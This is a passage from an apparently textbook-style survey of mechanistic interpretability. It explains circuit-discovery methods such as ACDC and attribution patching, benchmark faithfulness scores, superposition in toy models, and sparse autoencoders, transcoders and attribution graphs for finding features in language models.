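It took many rounds of experiments to find this circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts with the whole graph and moves from the output back towards the input. At each node, it takes one incoming edge at a time and replaces the activation on it with the value from the second prompt. The algorithm removes the edge permanently if

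*D*(model, circuit without the edge) − *D*(model, circuit) < τ,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

One of ACDC's test cases was a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

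The algorithm did less well at finding parts that work against the right answer. On the Mary and John task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, and found them only at very low thresholds when it used the divergence. Results also varied with the measure and the choice of second prompt, and in one case with the order in which the algorithm tested the edges. ACDC can miss redundant parts too. If either of two parts can do the job, it removes the one it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the other.

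### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. That is feasible for 32,000 edges but not for the largest models or the smallest parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a single prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids the separate runs by estimating each effect from a gradient:

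effect(*z*) ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · ∂*m*/∂*z*.

The gradient ∂*m*/∂*z*, computed on the original prompt, is the rate at which the measure *m* changes with each entry of *z*. The formula assumes that this rate stays constant from *z* to *z*′. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every part at once.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and kept those with the largest estimated effects. On two of three tasks, the result matched the hand-made circuit better than ACDC's did. This was surprising because the estimates were inaccurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Syed and colleagues suggested using gradients to prune the network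 first, then ACDC to refine the result.

The approximation fails whenever the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts what happens further away. For example, if *m* is the divergence from the model's original predictions, it is at its minimum of zero before any change. The gradient there is also zero, so every estimate is zero.

Attention heads can cause a similar failure. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions and scores one of them 8 points higher, giving it 99.97% of the attention. Small changes in this gap barely affect the share, so the gradient is close to zero. If patching changes the gap from 8 to −2, the share falls to 12%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about a third of a percentage point. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention shares exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

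Kramár and colleagues also found that a part's direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a part raises the logit difference by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01, and the part drops far down the ranking. To catch such cases, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation.

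Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the change, and hardly any from the curvature of the patched part itself. They add the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀ*H*δ, where δ = *z*′ − *z* and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *m*. This takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the path from *z* to *z*′ into five steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

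| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia (410 million weights), Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for choosing between names but barely helps for recalling facts, where the estimates remain unreliable. Such errors can change which components are included in the circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues identified as a previous-token head, has the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary and John task. The plain gradient underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, while the correction raises it to 12th.

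### Why one circuit can have many scores

The figure of 87% for the Mary and John circuit depends on how the researchers calculated it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Switching off connections between parts instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. For the version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Taking replacement values from individual three-name prompts, instead of averaging over those prompts, lowered the score. Sentences that begin "John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "Mary and John".

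A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in the real circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

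Miller and colleagues argue that part of this variation is unavoidable, because the type of ablation helps to define the task. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros removes the positions, which makes the connection essential. ACDC and two other algorithms had seemed to do badly on this model because the reference circuit assumed ablation with zeros, while the algorithms used activations from other inputs. When both used the same ablation, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

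For the same reason, the Mary and John circuit explains how GPT-2 small selects between names but not how it predicts that a name should come next. Mean ablation preserves the information used for that prediction.

A circuit also depends on the prompts that researchers use to find it. Wang and colleagues' account didn't cover the sentences with a repeated "Mary", where the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". This never happens in the original templates. The dependence is stronger across tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the faithfulness of circuits in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. A circuit for arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on the Mary and John task. A circuit of the same size, found using an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt, scored 0.92 and 0.84.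 The search returns a circuit that fits its prompts, and that circuit may combine several mechanisms.

### How current methods score

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare search methods on a common test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), fix the prompts, the replacement values and the measure. They define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

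*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the network. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The benchmark then averages the distance |1 − *f*| over all sizes, so lower scores are better. The table shows results for randomly chosen edges, for attribution patching, and for a version with integrated gradients, which takes gradients at several points between the two prompts.

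| Task and model | Random | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

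Integrated gradients did best on average across models and tasks. The methods' circuits matched the full model very closely on the two tasks that researchers had studied for years, and less closely on school science questions. However, the scores depend little on the smallest circuits, because those with under 2% of the edges make up only a fiftieth of the range. A method can score 0.03 even if these circuits recover almost nothing. In GPT-2 small, 2% is already about 640 edges, more than most people could make sense of.

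Exact activation patching did not always do better than the gradient methods that approximate it. On the Mary and John task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small (lower is better) but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

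The best entries in a public competition on the benchmark made small improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. An entry that included this filtering scored 0.01 on the Mary and John task in Qwen 2.5, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, much worse than plain attribution patching.

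A method from October 2026 accounts for interactions between parts. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), its circuits had an average distance from the full model of about 0.24 across twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 0.92 for a rival method called MAttr. MAttr's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes, but they often favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

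A higher faithfulness score may not mean a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same search method produced from different random starts. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on new prompts than another the search had already found. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, therefore evaluates each circuit in six ways, including checking whether the search finds a similar circuit from a different sample of prompts. A further question is whether several different circuits could explain the same behaviour equally well.

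All these methods return a list of parts and connections, and someone still has to work out what each part does. Wang and colleagues could describe their circuit in words only because they also examined where each head attends, what it copies and how the model reacts to altered signals. Even then, they could not explain how the induction heads produce the position signal. They also left every MLP layer running throughout. The model can still do the task if almost any one of these layers is removed, but not if all the layers after the first are removed together. At this level of detail, an MLP layer with thousands of neurons is one node in the graph, so explaining what happens inside it requires smaller parts, such as neurons or learned features.

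## How superposition hides a network's features

Neurons are the obvious smaller parts of a network to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The most widely discussed explanation is superposition, in which the features' directions overlap, so each neuron takes part in many features. If this is right, the features are still in the network, but inspecting neurons one at a time will not reveal them.

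### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and stores two features along the diagonals:

feature 1 = (0.71, 0.71)  feature 2 = (0.71, −0.71)

Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. Adding the two activations gives a multiple of feature 1 alone, and subtracting them gives a multiple of feature 2 alone. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this code is a rotated version of one that gives each feature its own neuron. They reserve the term superposition for features whose directions overlap but whose values a single decoder can still recover with little error.

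Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which this happens even though the network has room to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights sometimes make one neuron the best match for two features, and the neuron can keep representing both if training also rewards sparse activity or adds noise.

Distributed representation is an older and broader idea, which Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Smolensky and others developed in the 1980s. The opposing view is that each neuron corresponds to one interpretable variable, which Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the local representation hypothesis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that "distributed" covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe,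 in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 objects to represent:

| Code | Neurons needed | What represents a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for red circles |
| Compositional | 8 | The neuron for red and the neuron for circles |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on, off, on, on |

The compositional code is distributed, because each object involves two neurons and each neuron takes part in several objects. But every neuron has a clear meaning that doesn't overlap with any other neuron's. The dense code is an extreme case of superposition. It packs 16 unrelated objects into four neurons, but it can represent only one object at a time, and for most of the colours and shapes, no weighted sum of the neurons picks them out.

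Olah points out that the two strategies compete for the same space. Four on-off neurons can store four features that occur in any combination, or 16 that never occur together. Real features probably fall in between, since a text could mention any of millions of things but mentions only a few at once. There is more room for superposition when features rarely occur together.

### A network with known features

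In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by training tiny networks on made-up data. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a vector *h* with only *d* entries, where *d* is less than *n*, and then restore it:

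*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column *w*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction that stands for feature *i*. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with each direction, which measures how far *h* points that way. Training minimises the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* costs. It stands in for the fact that some features help a real network's predictions more than others.

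When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it stores depends on how sparse they are. If all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

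Shi and colleagues show why with an even smaller case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the network stores *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Then ReLU(*h*) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) the second, unless both are on, in which case *h* is 0 and both seem to be off. The expected squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for a network that stores one feature and treats the other as always off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing the dimension cuts the error tenfold. A linear readout can never explain more than half the variation in either feature, so a researcher who tests for a feature with a weighted sum could get a poor result even though the next layer can recover the feature well.

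For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues separate the loss into two parts. When a single feature is active with value 1, the loss, summed over the possible choices of that feature, is

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(|*w*ᵢ|² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)².

The left-hand sum is the error from dropping or weakening features. The right-hand sum is the error from interference, which is activity in one feature that leaks into the readout of another. Negative overlaps add no error here because the ReLU turns them into zeros. A negative bias removes small positive overlaps too, but it also weakens every active feature.

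A feature's importance determines whether it gets space in the network. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, the less important feature was either ignored or shared the dimension, and a feature that was important enough could take over the dimension. The shift between these outcomes was sudden. Features that tended to occur together were represented at right angles where possible, and features that never occurred together were represented in opposite directions.

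### The pentagon, worked through

The pentagon is small enough to calculate by hand. Number the features 1 to 5 in order around it, and give each direction a length of 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. Features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.809. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours, so the readout is

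*x*′ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *h* − 0.309).

| Active features (value 1) | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the network identifies it correctly, but the bias lowers its readout from 1 to 0.691. Trained networks partly compensate by lengthening the feature directions. When two neighbouring features are active, each adds 0.309 to the other's readout, which cancels the bias and makes both readouts correct.

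When features 1 and 3 are active together, however, each subtracts 0.809 from the other, leaving 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, so it comes out at 0.618 − 0.309 = 0.309. The output therefore misses both active features and includes feature 2, which is inactive. A better decoder would not help, because *w*₁ + *w*₃ equals 0.618 × *w*₂, so the two numbers in *h* are the same as if feature 2 were active alone at a strength of 0.618.

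This trade-off is worthwhile as long as such pairs are rare. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 1% have exactly two that are not neighbours. If each is active on 30% of inputs, about 15% have such a pair. The mistakes therefore occur mostly in unusual combinations, the kind that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about. Someone could also look for these mistakes on purpose. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors.

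### How many features fit

A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to each other. If small overlaps are allowed, the number grows exponentially with *d*, even when the directions are chosen at random. One can choose at least about e^(*d*ε²/4) directions with no two overlapping by more than ε. With 10,000 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, that is e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions.

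Fitting the feature directions in is easier than reading the features out, because interference grows with the number of features active at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved conditions under which the toy model's readout correctly identifies every active feature, assuming each feature is either on or off. When features far outnumber the *d* dimensions, even the best arrangement has overlaps of about 1/√*d*. If *k* active features all interfere in the same direction, their interference adds up to about *k*/√*d*, which is as large as the signal once *k* reaches √*d*. For the best-spread arrangements, the researchers can guarantee a correct readout for every possible combination only up to roughly this number of active features.

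If the active features are random, much of their interference cancels, and the readout almost always works for up to about *d*/log *n* of them. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee for 10,000 dimensions and a million features covers about 100 active features in the worst case and about 700 in the random case. The same gap between errors that cancel and errors that might all add up appeared in the compact proofs.

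The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that works for every combination of *k* active features needs dimensions that grow roughly as *k*² log *n*. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with *h* needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*). For ten active features out of a million, again ignoring constants, the linear map needs about 1,400 dimensions and the search about 115. A researcher can run such a search, but a layer of a network cannot do it in one step. All these results also assume that the decoder knows the features' directions. In a trained network, researchers must first find those directions, and guarantees that they can do so depend on stronger assumptions about the data.

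### Computing with overlapping features

Storing a feature and reading it back leaves it unchanged, but most of a network's work is calculating new features from old ones. Computing in superposition means doing this with fewer neurons than separate mechanisms would need.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute absolute values. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), each feature normally needs two neurons, so 100 features need 200. The networks had only 40. When the features were active 30% of the time, each neuron served one feature. At 0.1%, every neuron served many, and the network still gave a useful approximation. Between these rates, many neurons had one main feature and a few weaker ones. Someone who looked only at what excites such a neuron most strongly would think it had a single meaning.

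The researchers also worked out how some of the sharing worked. In simplified form, one neuron computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − ½*x*₂) and feeds output 1 with a weight of ½ and output 2 with a weight of 2. If *x*₁ = 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds a correct 1 to output 1 and an error of 4 to output 2. If *x*₂ = −1, the activation is ½, which adds a correct 1 to output 2 and an error of only ¼ to output 1. Nearly all the interference is therefore from feature 1 to output 2. Another neuron cancels it by pushing output 2 far below zero whenever *x*₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative value into zero. Anyone who examined that second neuron by itself would conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2, although the task does not connect them.

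In theory, a layer has to be much wider to compute many features than to store them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that find which pairs of features are on together. If few of *N* pairs are on at once, a layer can store the answers in a number of dimensions proportional to log *N*. To compute the answers, the weights have to specify which pairs to check and where to put each answer, which takes about *N* log *N* bits. A layer of width *m* has about *m*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, *m* has to be at least about √(*N* log *N*). For a million pairs, ignoring constants, storing takes about 20 dimensions and computing takes about 4,500 neurons. This limit applies to a design that has to work for any choice of pairs, and one particular set may need far fewer neurons.

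Shi and colleagues describe a network that checks every pair among *n* features by sharing neurons between pairs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are on. To check one pair, a later layer averages the outputs of the neurons that read both features. The number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log *n*, but that still comes to about 25 billion neurons for a million features. The design proves that such sharing is possible in principle, but it provides little information about networks of realistic size.

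The existence of such solutions doesn't mean that training finds them, and one of the standard examples has not held up well. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU(*x*ᵢ) for each of 100 sparse inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. So it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

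Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the set-up. The original network also passed its inputs to the output through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. This makes the task equivalent to training a plain layer on

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where *M* is a matrix of small numbers that mixes other inputs into each target. When the researchers set *M* to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network that had already learned the better solution and trained it further without *M*, it fell back to the loss of the obvious one. A larger *M* gave a larger advantage, up to a point. The network was apparently exploiting the mixing and not computing the extra functions. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how it did so, hence the "probably" in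 their title, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs.

The same survey reports that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the output moved with it. So training can produce computation in superposition in a small network, but on this task it did so only when the loss penalized large errors heavily enough.

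### Why individual weights become hard to read

Superposition causes problems even after researchers have found every feature. They can calculate how strongly one feature directly affects another by multiplying the matrices between them, which gives a virtual weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when features share dimensions, the virtual weights between them must share dimensions too, and many of these weights are only side effects of this sharing.

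The pentagon again makes this concrete. Its job is to copy each feature to the output, so ideally each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other four. The actual virtual weights from feature 1 to features 1 to 5 are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309.

Of the network's 25 virtual weights, 20 are interference weights, which do nothing useful for the task. Some are nearly as large as the real ones. Someone reading these weights would correctly calculate that feature 1 strongly inhibits feature 3, but would mistake this interference for something the network had learned to do.

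In a more complicated toy model, Olah and colleagues found that real weights and interference weights overlap in size, so researchers cannot remove the interference just by ignoring small weights. Training a second copy of the model from a different random start helps to tell the two kinds apart, because only the real weights tend to agree between copies. A more direct test is to remove one virtual weight and see whether the loss rises. Neither method is practical for a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

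Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the removal test to a real but very small transformer. It has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a residual stream with 256 entries, which must carry information about 4,096 tokens. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts the final "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, so it does little damage, and training has left it in place.

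To study the whole model, the researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network with sparsely active units that imitates how the layer turns inputs into outputs. They wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million, and estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Nearly all the weights with the greatest effect were helpful.

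This still left about 100 million virtual weights, too many for a short explanation. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights lowered the loss on average. By one estimate, keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times as many as the original model has. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that they chose the wrong parts, and that the same computation would look sparser if described in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens.

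### Evidence from real networks

The "utions" weight is unusually clean evidence because the features are tokens, which are known in advance. Most other evidence depends on guessing what the features are. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a study of word vectors in which the vector for "tie" is roughly a sum of directions, mainly those for clothing and competition results. Shi and colleagues discuss a toy model in which interference causes the errors and loss is proportional to 1 divided by the network's width. A fit to open language models gave the width an exponent of 0.91, compared with the predicted 1. But this analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the output layer, so it provides no evidence about the layers in between.

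Another argument is based on how much models have learned. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that researchers had extracted 13 million features from a version of Claude, including some for San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that the model had also learned about individual coffee shops and street corners. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested to him that the model had at least a hundred times as many features, most of them perhaps too rare to find. This estimate assumes that each place has its own feature, but a model could instead represent a coffee shop as a combination of more common features, as the compositional code does with red circles.

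Polysemantic neurons are the most common observation, and the toy models reproduce several facts about them, including that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. However, Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accidents of training. In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether the MLP neurons of language models are in superposition at all.

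The toy models also assume that each feature is a single direction, but some features in language models vary along curves or take up several dimensions. Anthropic argues in a note that most of the reasoning still works as long as features combine by addition and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger. If those properties didn't hold, researchers would have to rethink what a weight between features means.

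Elhage and colleagues considered training networks without any superposition. In their toy models, penalizing activations removed it but raised the loss. They expected removing it to hurt a large model much more, because superposition lets the model store facts that come up less than once in a million words. Researchers can instead leave the network as it is and use sparse autoencoders to look for the overlapping directions after training.

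## Circuits built from learned features

Training a network without superposition would not guarantee interpretable neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models had no superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Training can favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, because they can give a lower loss. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help predict four equally likely tokens, A to D, each indicated by its own feature. If the neuron responds only to A's feature, the model predicts A with certainty but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A's and B's features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or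 about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues instead looked for features in networks that were already trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ in activation space. The autoencoder calculates how active each entry is and adds up the directions in those proportions:

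*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training chooses the encoder vectors *e*ᵢ, the directions *d*ᵢ and the biases *b*ᵢ and *c* to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations, so the autoencoder leaves most of them at zero. This term includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

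The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, shows how the penalty favours the right directions. Take five entries with *e*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ = −0.309 and *d*ᵢ = 1.447*w*ᵢ. If feature 1 is active alone, then *x* = *w*₁, entry 1 has activation 0.691 and the others have 0. The reconstruction is exact, since 0.691 × 1.447*w*₁ = *w*₁, and the penalty is λ. A dictionary with one entry for each end of the two axes would also reconstruct every feature exactly, but it would usually need two entries at once, for an average penalty of about 1.3λ.

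Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder because they worried that more powerful search methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as powerful as one. They applied the autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features.

The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest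 dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

These results showed whether the method would work on a large model, but they are now dated because later training methods leave far fewer entries unused. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, of which only 7% were inactive. But even a very large dictionary does not show how the model computes one feature from another.

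### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector at one point in the network and leaves the MLP layers as they were. To follow one feature's influence through an MLP layer, a researcher still has to go through the layer's neurons, and the result depends on the input. A transcoder uses the same equations as the autoencoder but learns to produce the MLP layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. Leaving attention aside, only addition in the residual stream then separates a feature *i* from a later feature *j*. The direct contribution of *i* to the input of *j* is

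*f*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ).

The activation *f*ᵢ changes from prompt to prompt, while the dot product comes from the transcoders' weights alone.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *f*ᵏ is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, the reconstructed MLP output at layer *l* is

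*ŷ*ˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ *D*ᵏ→ˡ *f*ᵏ,

where the matrix *D*ᵏ→ˡ holds the directions that features from layer *k* write at layer *l*.

| Method | What it reads | What it reproduces | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | The same activations | The vector at that point |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP layer | That layer's output | One MLP layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The outputs of all MLP layers | Every MLP layer |

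Cross-layer features help because models often strengthen the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version put all of them in the first layer. This makes the circuit easier to read but can hide real steps. For example, the layer-by-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer version did not.

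Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. When they replaced every MLP layer of the research model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out those on which the model was more than 80% confident.

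### How to build an attribution graph

A replacement that changes half of the predictions is too inaccurate to explain individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt, and then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts influenced which others on that prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Correct the replacement model.** At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. Fix the attention patterns, meaning the shares of attention that each head gives to each position, at the values they have in the original model. Do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
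2. **Calculate the edges.** The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms added in step 1 and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is *A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, the source's activation times its effective weight. This weight sums all the routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, without passing through another feature.
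3. **Prune the graph.** Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.
4. **Group the features.** Combine features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". The researchers do this by hand.
5. **Intervene in the original model.** Strengthen or weaken a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

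Because everything non-linear between the features is fixed or replaced, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input. For example, a source with activation 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 contributes 2. If an error term contributes 0.7 and a third node contributes −0.3, the target's input is 2.4. The target is active if this exceeds its threshold.

Pruning has to count indirect influence as well. The researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges, and a matrix formula adds up the paths of every length:

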